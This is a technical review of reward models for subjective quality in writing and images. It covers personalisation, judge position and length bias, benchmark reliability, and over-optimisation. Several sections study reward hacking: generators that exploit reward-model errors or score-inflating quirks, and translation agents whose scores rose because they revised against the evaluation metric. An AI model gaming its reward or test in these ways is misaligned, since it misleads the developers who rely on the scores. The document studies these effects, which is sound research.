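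This is better evidence for personalisation than Maerten and colleagues' comparison, because both versions were trained on the same collection. When Stability AI presented the collection, experts predicted users' choices 68.0% of the time and a pooled model 70.2%, although on a different test set. This suggests that a judge who doesn't know the user can't do much better than about 70%. The gain from personalisation might be smaller for prompts on new subjects. Bai, Hu and colleagues held back individual choices, not whole prompts, so a user's training and test pairs may include similar pictures.

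When each person has made too few choices to train an individual model, a developer can train one model for each group of similar people, such as the two clusters of readers that Marco and colleagues found. This only helps if the groups reflect real differences in taste. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 people into two groups and trained a model for each. The models reached 53.2% and 52.7% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for a single model trained on everyone's data, so all three were barely better than guessing.

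Some people don't fit neatly into one group. Someone might like ornate furniture but plain clothes. *PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues) therefore describes each user as a mixture of several basic types. *P-GenRM* (Zhang and colleagues) combines a generative judge's information about a user with the preferences of similar users, which improved results by about 3%.

A developer can also train a model to adapt quickly to new users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) adapts a model to many users in turn, using a few comparisons from each, and adjusts the starting point so that the adapted versions become more accurate. A new user's model starts from that point. *PerSPL* (2026) starts with a few of a user's choices, has the model estimate that user's preferences among other answers, and trains on those estimates too. This adds training data when a user has made few choices, but could also reinforce early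 mistakes.

The choice of examples also matters, because a picture that nearly everyone likes reveals little about any one person's taste. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) selects images that people disagree about, and images the user rated very differently from the average.

### A limit on learning from binary choices

A language model can also adapt to a person when its prompt includes their earlier choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple model of this kind can remain wrong about a new person no matter how many of their choices the prompt includes.

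The proof concerns a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a simplified form of attention. It assumes that each person has a weight for every feature and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, the network takes the difference between the two items' features and reverses its sign if the person chose the second item. It then averages these differences over all pairs and applies a fixed linear rule, learned from other people's data, to turn the average into a prediction.

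This fails because the average doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of the preference. Suppose each pair differs by one unit of ornament. Someone whose weight for ornament is 1 chooses the more ornate item 73% of the time, which gives an average of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Someone with a weight of 4 chooses it 98% of the time, which gives an average of 0.96. A linear rule that correctly converts the first average to a weight of 1 would convert the second to 2.1 instead of 4.

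That error can reverse a prediction. Someone might give colour a weight of 1 and ornament a weight of 4. If one design has three more units of colour than another and one less unit of ornament, the true difference in score is 3 − 4 = −1, so this person will usually reject it. The rule gives ornament a weight of only 2.1, so it calculates a difference of 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 and predicts that they will choose it.

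Sun and colleagues get past this limit by recording how long each choice takes, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. If choosing the first item counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, then:

difference in score = ½ × average choice ÷ average time

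In the model's units of time, the person with a weight of 1 takes 0.23 on average and the person with a weight of 4 takes 0.12. The formula gives ½ × 0.46 ÷ 0.23 = 1 and ½ × 0.96 ÷ 0.12 = 4, which are the correct weights.

The strength of a person's preference affects how consistently they choose, so a method that isn't restricted to a linear rule can recover that strength from enough binary choices. The Bradley-Terry fit that Bai, Hu and colleagues used is one such method. Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but their proof covers only linear rules.

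Even so, the problem also appeared in simulations with a complete language model, GPT-2. Without response times, its accuracy was 92.5% for simulated people like those in its training data and 69.4% for a new type of person. With response times, it was 90.5% and 87.5%. The researchers also used data from 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from the pair they chose. Given 16 choices from a new group, GPT-2 predicted the group's other choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. Given four choices, its accuracy was 58.1% without response times and 60.5% with them.

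Response times can be hard to collect, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. For stories, they would also be hard to interpret, because people would spend much of the time reading. Asking people how strongly they prefer the winner might be a simpler way to get the same information.

### Average, personal or expert taste

A model of average judgments needs less data from each person because it learns from everyone's judgments, and it is less likely to fail completely for any one person. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) compared a pooled reward model with separate models for each user. The models had to pick the best of up to 30 texts written in a user's style, and the researchers scored each text by its overlap with what the user had really written. For product reviews, the personal models' scores correlated slightly better with this measure on average (0.43 compared with 0.40).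 But for 25% of users, the personal model gave nearly every text the same score, so it could not help choose between them. The pooled model never failed in this way, and it picked better texts overall.

These users had the longest histories in the dataset, so personal models would probably do worse for ordinary users. The pooled model also had limits. For academic paper titles, it tended to prefer the worse candidates in 46% of cases and did no better overall than random selection. Zhang and He improved the personal models by training them to estimate their own uncertainty, which gave unpredictable examples less influence. With 30 candidates, these models closed between 51% and 84% of the gap to a perfect selector.

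A personalized model can also fail to capture how its user differs from other people. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several methods by giving each user the settings fitted to somebody else. The quality of the selected texts changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can use the same swap to check whether a personalized model has learned anything about its user.

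Good benchmark results may not carry over to real people, because some benchmarks use simulated users. In one dataset used in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), each user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models. A method that learns weights over shared scores will suit such users, but real people's preferences may be more complex.

The case for personal models is strongest where people have different and lasting tastes, as Leder and colleagues found for abstract art. The best evidence that such models can work is Bai, Hu and colleagues' test on real users. Maerten and colleagues used their model to adjust an image generator's prompts to the tastes of six people, who then compared the pictures without knowing how they were made. The fitted scores imply that people preferred a picture adjusted to their own taste over an unadjusted one about 57% of the time, and over one adjusted to another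 person's taste about 54% of the time. Personalisation therefore accounted for roughly half of the improvement, although six people is a very small sample.

Personal models may also narrow what people see. If someone picks a few plain designs and an app shows them only plain ones after that, they can't show that they would also like some ornate ones, or that their taste has changed. Bai, Hu and colleagues warn that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences and that stored preferences may reveal sensitive information. Their experiments measured how well the model fitted past choices, so they can't show whether the model narrows later ones. An app could reduce the risk by regularly including items outside the user's predicted taste.

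The argument for expert panels is that experts notice things other readers miss and agree more about what is good. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 graduates of creative-writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers to compare pairs of short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors, one by a trained writer and the other by an AI model. When the models worked only from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The experts also agreed more with each other about writing quality, scoring 0.41 to the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

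The experts were also responding to real features of the text, since they marked down passages that an AI detector recognised as AI-written, partly because of clichés. The general readers did not. But a model trained on the experts' verdicts would often have chosen the passage that most general readers liked less. The experts had also written the human passages. None judged their own work, but their similar training may have contributed to both their agreement with each other and their preference for human writing.

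*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay preferences depended on the kind of AI writing. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI and lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. The gap fell to 6.7 points when the AI was trained on the work of the author it was imitating. Before choosing which group to follow, a developer can check whether experts and users disagree about the specific outputs being judged.

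An app that recommends stories can start with the average reader's preferences and adapt as each reader makes more choices. Developers of a tool for professional editors have good reason to follow experts' judgments instead. A filter for training data serves no single user. If it kept only what the majority preferred in the opening example, it would discard every plain design. The developer could preserve both styles by scoring each design separately for the two groups and keeping whatever either group liked.

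## Testing what the model has learned

A reward model can do fairly well on a test without judging quality, as the AI detector did on Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparisons. To find out what a model has learned, a developer needs to compare its accuracy with the best possible, show it each pair in both orders, remove clues such as length, try it on unfamiliar genres, and check its choices with new readers. The checks at the start of this list take almost no work, so it makes sense to run them first.

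### Reading an accuracy figure

Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on the accuracy ceiling. If the ceiling is 75%, the model has covered 20 of the 25 points between guessing (50%) and the best possible result, but if the ceiling is 95%, it has covered only 20 of 45.

The number of test pairs matters too. For an accuracy *p* on *n* pairs, the margin of error is about:

margin = 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

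At 70% accuracy, 100 pairs give a margin of error of 9 points, and 1,000 pairs give a margin of 3. These margins assume that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs that all contain the same brilliant story are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so the real margin is often wider. Test pairs should also share no stories with the training pairs, because the model may have memorised which stories won.

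### Showing each pair in both orders

A generative judge that reads two texts together may change its answer when their order is swapped, unlike a model that scores each text separately. Tong and colleagues count a verdict only if it is right in both orders, so a judge that guesses independently each time scores 25% on average (½ × ½), and one that always picks the first text scores zero. But a judge that follows a fixed, irrelevant rule, such as picking the text whose title comes first alphabetically, still scores about 50%, because swapping the texts doesn't change its choice. A score of 40% is therefore better than independent guessing but isn't evidence of taste.

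Other researchers score the same test differently. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two orders, which brings the expected score from guessing back to 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie when the verdict changes with the order.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the rule for scoring pairs where its choice changes with the order of the texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed language models 263 pairs of creative texts in both orders. The pairs came from WritingPreferenceBench, the test set behind *Beyond Correctness*. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.7% accuracy, and its choice changed with the order on 46.0% of pairs. Each of those pairs counts as half right in the average, so GPT-5.2 was right in both orders on 52.7 − 23.0 = 29.7% of pairs. The same verdicts therefore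 give an accuracy of 30% if both orders must be right, 53% if the two orders are averaged, and 55% if the developer drops the pairs where the choice changed.

The last two columns below apply this calculation to every judge, assuming that each one always picked a winner.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Choice changed with order | Right in both orders | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 64% | 21% | 53% | 68% |
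| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 62% | 16% | 54% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 37% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 27% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 12% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge, but its consistent verdicts were right only 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice on most pairs when the order was swapped and was right on 72% of the rest, probably because those pairs had a clear difference. *FiRE* (2026), a test of translation judges, also warns that a judge can keep its verdict in both orders and still disagree with people.

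Position bias also varies in direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when the order of two summaries decided Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, the model almost always chose the second. The judge of edited videos in *MEDit-Bench* (2026) favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely favoured either position on the summaries, despite its trouble with creative writing. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on the kind of item the model will judge.

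Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a changed verdict matters more when the two items are further apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-probability of the data by exactly the gap between the two scores. A reversal is strong evidence of error if people prefer A to B by 8 to 2, but it barely changes the log-probability if they split almost evenly, because the gap is then near zero.

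They tested six judges on 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on 200 student essays. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, kept its verdict on only 22% of the pairs of passages, yet the ranking built from all its verdicts correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78% of the pairs and did about the same, at 0.69. Across both collections, the judges that ranked the texts best were those that stayed consistent on pairs whose two texts were furthest apart.

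This is reassuring for someone filtering a varied collection, but less so for someone choosing among one generator's outputs, where most pairs are close.

### Length and other confounds

Language models often prefer longer answers, even when the extra text is repetitive or irrelevant. Chen and colleagues describe an answer of about 12,000 tokens to a question about simulating a chemical catalyst. It included a lot of background but only a few sentences on what the user had asked. People gave it a score of 5.87, while Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26.

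The simplest check is to measure how often a rule that always picks the longer text would be right. On Fein and colleagues' Reddit pairs before balancing, that rule would have been right 65% of the time, so a reward model with 66% accuracy on them might have learned only to prefer longer text.

Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the longer story won and pairs where the shorter one won is more informative than a single figure. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. If longer stories won 65% of the pairs, its overall accuracy is 72.5%, and on a balanced set it is 65%. Both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model does worse than guessing when the shorter story is better. The same test works for any feature the developer can measure, such as headings in a text or the brightness of a photograph.

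A longer story may still be better because more happens in it, and balancing the lengths can't distinguish this from a bias towards length. To test for the bias, the developer can pad a story with repetition, confirm that readers don't like it more, and check whether the model scores it higher.

### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* tried to remove the confounds before testing. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, across 51 categories from science fiction to slogans. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. Annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text,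 the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not very different. That left 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

The four score-only reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, and the best generative judge reached 81.8%. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning.

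| Reward model | How it judges | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

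The full results support that conclusion much less strongly than the headline figures do. The 81.8% comes from one model in one language, and the other two generative judges scored between 50% and 63%. The 52.7% is an average over both languages. Averaged the same way, the three generative judges score about 65%, which reduces the gap between the two types from 29 points to 12. All three generative judges also come from one series, RM-R1, and all reason before judging, so reasoning first probably doesn't explain why the best of them scored 19 points higher in English than a larger model in the series.

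The score-only group is also an odd sample. It includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, which nobody would expect to recognise a good story. RM-Mistral, the best of the four models in the group, did as well in English as the 14-billion-parameter generative judge.

The published results also appear to contain errors. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same English average and the same English score in seven of eight genres, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different models. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the score-only average to just 53.5%, but the true figure for the affected model is unknown. The best Chinese score for a generative judge is 64.5% in the text but 73.3% in the table.

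The pairs may contain clues that have little to do with creativity. The scoring guide gives a 1 to texts that follow a rigid template, such as a subheading for every paragraph, or that use the wrong language. The median losing text in Chinese scored 1, so a model could judge many of those pairs correctly by spotting a template. The texts also look loosely matched for length. Among the English pairs, the standard deviation of length was three times as large for winners as for losers (1,802 against 593), which could not happen if the two texts in every pair were nearly equal in length. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't report the accuracy of always picking the longer text, which would show how much this matters.

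Discarding pairs that annotators disagreed on makes the labels more reliable and raises the accuracy ceiling, but it also limits the benchmark to shared taste, and to pairs where the difference was fairly clear. Four people annotated all the English pairs after eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements. Their agreement may partly reflect that training, and a model that predicts their judgments well might do worse with other readers. *Beyond Correctness* gives no accuracy for a new human judge, so it is unclear how close 81.8% is to the ceiling.

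A later test, *RMGAP* (2026), suggests the opposite about written reasoning. The leading score-only model scored 67.7% on writing tasks and 65.9% on reasoning tasks, while a generative judge scored 62.4% on writing and 65.7% on reasoning. *RMGAP* suggests that generative judges are worse at recognizing the style people wanted when texts are long. Even if reasoning makes a judge more accurate on fixed pairs, it may not make the judge more useful in practice, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges trained to reason were more accurate on test pairs but worse for training a generator.

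The general-purpose models may be better judges than their scores suggest. The protocol in *Beyond Correctness* doesn't mention showing the texts in both orders, and a strong position bias pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50% whatever its preferences. But position bias can't explain why OpenAI's o3 was right on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, since random guessing on 600 pairs would almost never score that low. The model must have had consistent preferences that conflicted with the annotators'.

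Chen and colleagues tested newer models on a sample of the benchmark and found accuracies from 51% to 64%, so a year of general progress had not solved the problem. Written criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 53% to 57%, but the average for all eight judges stayed at 58%. Stronger models have come out since, and a developer should rerun the test before assuming that they share the weakness.

### Moving to a new genre

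A reward model trained on Reddit stories may be useless for film scripts. The simplest test is to leave a whole genre out of the training data and then measure the model's accuracy on it. Leaving out all the text from one generator shows whether the model has learned to recognise one system's style.

*Beyond Correctness* reports large differences between genres. On Chinese poetry, Skywork-Gemma scores 81.8% and AceMath scores 18.2%. Almost all the scores for this genre are multiples of one eleventh, so these two models got 9 and 2 pairs right out of 11. With 11 pairs, a model guessing at random would have a margin of error of 30 points either side of 50%. Most of the instability the paper finds in small genres could therefore be chance.

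The scores on English scripts suggest a test set of only about 23 pairs. The 14 general-purpose models averaged 32%, and 13 of them scored below 50%, while RM-Mistral scored 78%. Independent guessing would not put nearly every model below 50%. Either the models tend to prefer scripts that the annotators disliked, or a handful of unusual pairs misled them all. Testing a few dozen more scripts would probably show which explanation is right.

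### Asking new readers

Labels collected for one set of items can't show how well a model will judge items of higher quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests this with short stories. The researchers built an AI judge to score stories from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion and narrative complexity. They used an older set of 97 stories to choose the best combination of models and prompts, and on most of those stories the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with people's scores.

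They then used the judge on 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before answering and the other from a more conventional model. Seven undergraduates read the same pairs without knowing which model had written which story.

The judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher total in 59 of the 60 pairs, and preferred it in 89% of comparisons on the separate qualities. The readers preferred it in 58% of those comparisons, and in 55% when asked which story was better overall.

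Those figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the readers' percentages are shares of votes. If readers had split 60 to 40 in favour of the reasoning model on every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would have chosen that model every time. The stories from DeepSeek's models are better evidence of disagreement. Readers gave the reasoning model, R1, only 43% of their overall votes against its predecessor, V3, yet the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The readers' preference for V3 was not statistically clear, but their votes don't support such a lopsided result for R1.

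The readers also disagreed with one another. Two readers agreed on a typical comparison 54% of the time, barely more than chance, and the share of a reader's overall votes that went to reasoning models ranged from 37% to 80%. If all the pairs were equally divisive, a model that always picked the more popular story would match an individual reader only about 64% of the time. People had agreed far more about the original stories, which differed much more in quality.

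The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (the correlation between sentence length and score was −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. This doesn't prove that sentence length caused the scores, which may reflect something else about those stories.

All five versions of the AI judge that the researchers tested preferred the reasoning models, so trying several judges would not have revealed the problem. Repeating the test would not have helped either. In *MEDit-Bench*, the video judge gave the same verdict on 83–87% of pairs across repeated runs, but its verdicts were only weakly related to people's.

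Translation lets researchers test AI writing against professional work. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared the published English translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions that AI agents had drafted, reviewed and revised. Fifteen keen readers each read and compared both versions of two excerpts, about 8,000 words long. A day later they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words.

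After reading whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could easily be chance. In the close reading, they preferred it in 522 of 772 judgments, or 68%. The result varied widely by book, and readers chose the machine's version of one novel 88% of the time.

All the automatic metrics scored the machine translations higher than the human ones. One of them, LiTransProQA, has a language model answer questions about the quality of a translation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the machine versions averaged 0.996 and the human ones 0.920. LiTransProQA's scores correlated slightly negatively with readers' preferences, as did those of two older metrics, MetricX and COMETKiwi.

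The AI agents had used a modified version of LiTransProQA's questions to review and revise their drafts, in effect practising for the test, which explains its result. This can't explain the results for the other two metrics, which the agents didn't use in revision. COMETKiwi had the most negative correlation, at −0.32.

Human readers are also an imperfect standard. Ferstler and colleagues' readers could not reliably tell which translation was the machine's, but in 28 of 30 cases they believed the one they preferred was human. Their beliefs about AI may have influenced their preferences, or they may have assumed that the better version was human. A developer testing taste should therefore either not tell readers that some texts are AI-written or ask them to guess only after they have chosen.

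Pairs of readers preferred the same version for 64% of the short passages, but for only 6 of 15 books (40%) when they judged a whole excerpt. Short passages therefore give more consistent data, but a model that predicts preferences between them may not predict which novels people will enjoy.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing a model's scores with readers' judgments shows whether the model is wrong, but seldom why. Changing one feature of a text and measuring how the score changes can get closer to the cause.

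In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) wrote six worse versions of each of several famous passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. One version used plainer words, so that the house in Morrison's *Beloved* became "mean" instead of "spiteful". Others made the rhythm uniform, removed imagery, replaced the author's voice with neutral prose or broke up complex sentences. The sixth made all five changes. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five separate runs.

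| What Moëll made worse | Average loss in score |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery | 0.56 |
| Rhythm | 1.99 |
| Voice | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure | 2.78 |
| Everything | 5.64 |

On average, breaking up the sentences lowered the score almost seven times as much as simplifying the words did, a difference Moëll calls an order of magnitude. Yet praise for precise vocabulary was common in the model's written reasoning, so a judge's explanation is a poor guide to what changes its score. The effects also varied widely between authors. Neutral prose lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4.

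These numbers don't show which features matter most in general, because the edits were not the same size. Swapping a few words is a smaller change than rewriting a passage in another voice. The model also identified most of the famous texts by name in an earlier part of the study, so it may have scored the lightly edited versions partly on reputation. Using unpublished passages by good writers would avoid that.

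The experiment also had no human judges, so it can't show whether the model weights features wrongly. Readers, too, might care more about sentence structure than vocabulary. If a developer had people score the same versions, comparing the drops in their scores with the drops in the model's would show which features the model overvalues or ignores.

A second kind of test changes the wording in ways that should not affect the model's judgment. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs of responses that a reward model judges correctly. In each round, a program finds the words in both responses that the reward model is most sensitive to, and GPT-4o rewrites them while trying to keep the meaning. The process stops when the reward model's preference reverses, or after 15 rounds.

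On a set of comparisons about harmless answers, this rewording reversed 38%, 41% and 53% of the correct verdicts of three ordinary reward models. These are worst cases because the program searched for wording that would reverse the verdicts, and a random paraphrase would do so less often. The models that were most accurate before the rewording had the fewest reversals. The model with 53% reversals was 53% accurate beforehand, so many of its correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses that any change might have reversed.

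The method needs more care with fiction. Two answers to a factual question can use different words and be equally good, but rewording a story can ruin it, so readers have to confirm that they still prefer the same story afterward. Edits such as renaming a minor character or changing the typeface are safer. If a reward model reverses its verdict after one of these edits, it has a problem, and there is no need to check with readers.

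## Using the model to select outputs and train generators

Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* stories and keeps the one that scores highest, leaving the generator unchanged. Training the generator on these scores takes more work at the start, but afterwards it only has to write one story per prompt.

Either way, the developer tends to end up with stories that the reward model overrates. A story can have the highest score of 16 because it is very good or because the reward model made a large error in its favour, and usually both contribute. Even if the errors average zero over all 16 stories, they average above zero over the winners.

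### Picking the best of several outputs

Suppose the quality of a generator's stories is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The variances sum to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring story of 16 scores on average 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50 above the mean.

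Only part of that gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that it divides in proportion to the variances:

gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the fraction is a half, so true quality rises by 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. This reward model isn't unusually bad, since it would pick the better of two random stories 75% of the time.

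With errors like these, choosing from more stories always helps, but a few enormous errors can change that. Suppose one story in 1,000 has a quirk, such as an endlessly repeated phrase, that adds 20 to 2,000 points to its score and is unrelated to its quality. If any candidate has the quirk, a story with the quirk wins, and its quality is only average.

| Stories to choose from | Gain in score, normal errors | Gain in quality, normal errors | Gain in quality, with the quirk |
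|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The quirk barely matters with 16 stories, but with 10,000 it removes the whole benefit. Errors of this kind have heavy tails, so extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved more generally that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of the outputs above a cutoff falls to the overall average as the cutoff rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the errors follow a power law, the score and the true goal can become negatively correlated.

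The penalty for moving away from the original generator is meant to limit such errors during training. Developers measure the distance as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the trained generator's outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the errors have heavy tails. Suppose the original generator produces a text with a score of 1,000 once in a million outputs, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The average score goes up by 10 even if the other 99% of outputs don't improve. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two outputs.

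Best-of-*n* sampling is safer in this respect because it multiplies any output's probability by at most *n*. With 16 candidates, the text that scores 1,000 would appear at most 16 times in a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-*n* sampling avoids the most severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

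It is unclear how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave to 16,000 chatbot-written texts roughly followed a normal distribution. A deliberate search for extreme scores also found no sign of heavy tails. The best sequence scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they come from only two fairly small reward models, neither of which was built to judge taste.

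### Over-optimisation during training

Gao and colleagues found that optimising a generator too far against a reward model made its outputs worse, which could not happen if the reward model's errors were normal and independent of quality. Collecting enough human judgments to measure this would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a generator against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

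The pattern was regular enough to fit two formulas, in which *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are constants for each reward model:

gain from best-of-*n* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

gain from reinforcement learning = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The best-of-*n* formula implies that the gain peaks halfway to the distance at which it disappears. For example, if the gain disappears at *d* = 3 (choosing from about 22,000 outputs), it peaks at *d* = 1.5 (choosing from about 25). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

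A fall in quality means the errors break the assumptions of the simple example. One likely reason is that a reward model is less accurate on texts unlike the ones it learned from, and training leads the generator to produce more of such texts.

Methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

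### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used short stories to test whether the most accurate judge available is the best one to train a generator against.

The researchers first trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of Fein and colleagues' pairs of Reddit stories and used it as the reference for the whole study. It relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its choices. Some learned by imitation to answer A or B directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference on held-out pairs more often than the direct judges did.

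The researchers then used each judge to train a generator. The generator wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the winner more probable unless the two verdicts cancelled out. Because the generator wrote new stories at every step, the judges increasingly had to compare writing unlike the human stories they were trained on. Every ten steps, the researchers used the reference to compare the generator's stories with others and calculated an Elo rating from the results. Elo is a version of the Bradley-Terry score in which a 400-point lead means winning ten out of eleven comparisons.

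| Generator size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges produced the better generator in seven of the eight settings. Their generators led by an average of 126 points, which means the reference would choose their stories about 67% of the time. The intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not in the training. Each result comes from one training run, so repeating the training could give a different result.

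The most striking fall came when a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a generator of the same size. The generator's rating from the reference rose to 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same period, the training judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,971, so a developer watching only that judge would have seen steady improvement. The 302-point fall means that the reference would choose a story from step 320 over one from step 460 about 85% of the time. Individual ratings are noisy, and one comparable run jumped by 128 points in ten steps, but this fall is much larger.

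The main limit is that the reference was itself a model, so "better" and "worse" here mean better and worse according to that model. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody measured how well it agreed with people about the generators' stories. It was also an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges, so it may have shared some preferences with the answer-only ones. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

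The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, since the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. Even among reasoning judges, accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to which judge would train the better generator. One version of the 4-billion-parameter judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better generator than a later version with 82.3%. A developer choosing between judges should therefore train a small generator with each and have people compare their outputs.

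### A generator of research ideas

Tong and colleagues used their citation-trained judge to train Scientific Thinker, a generator that reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. They trained it on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025 and tested it on 200 others from those months and 200 from August to December. For each test paper, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on whether the trained generator or its original version had proposed the idea with higher potential impact.

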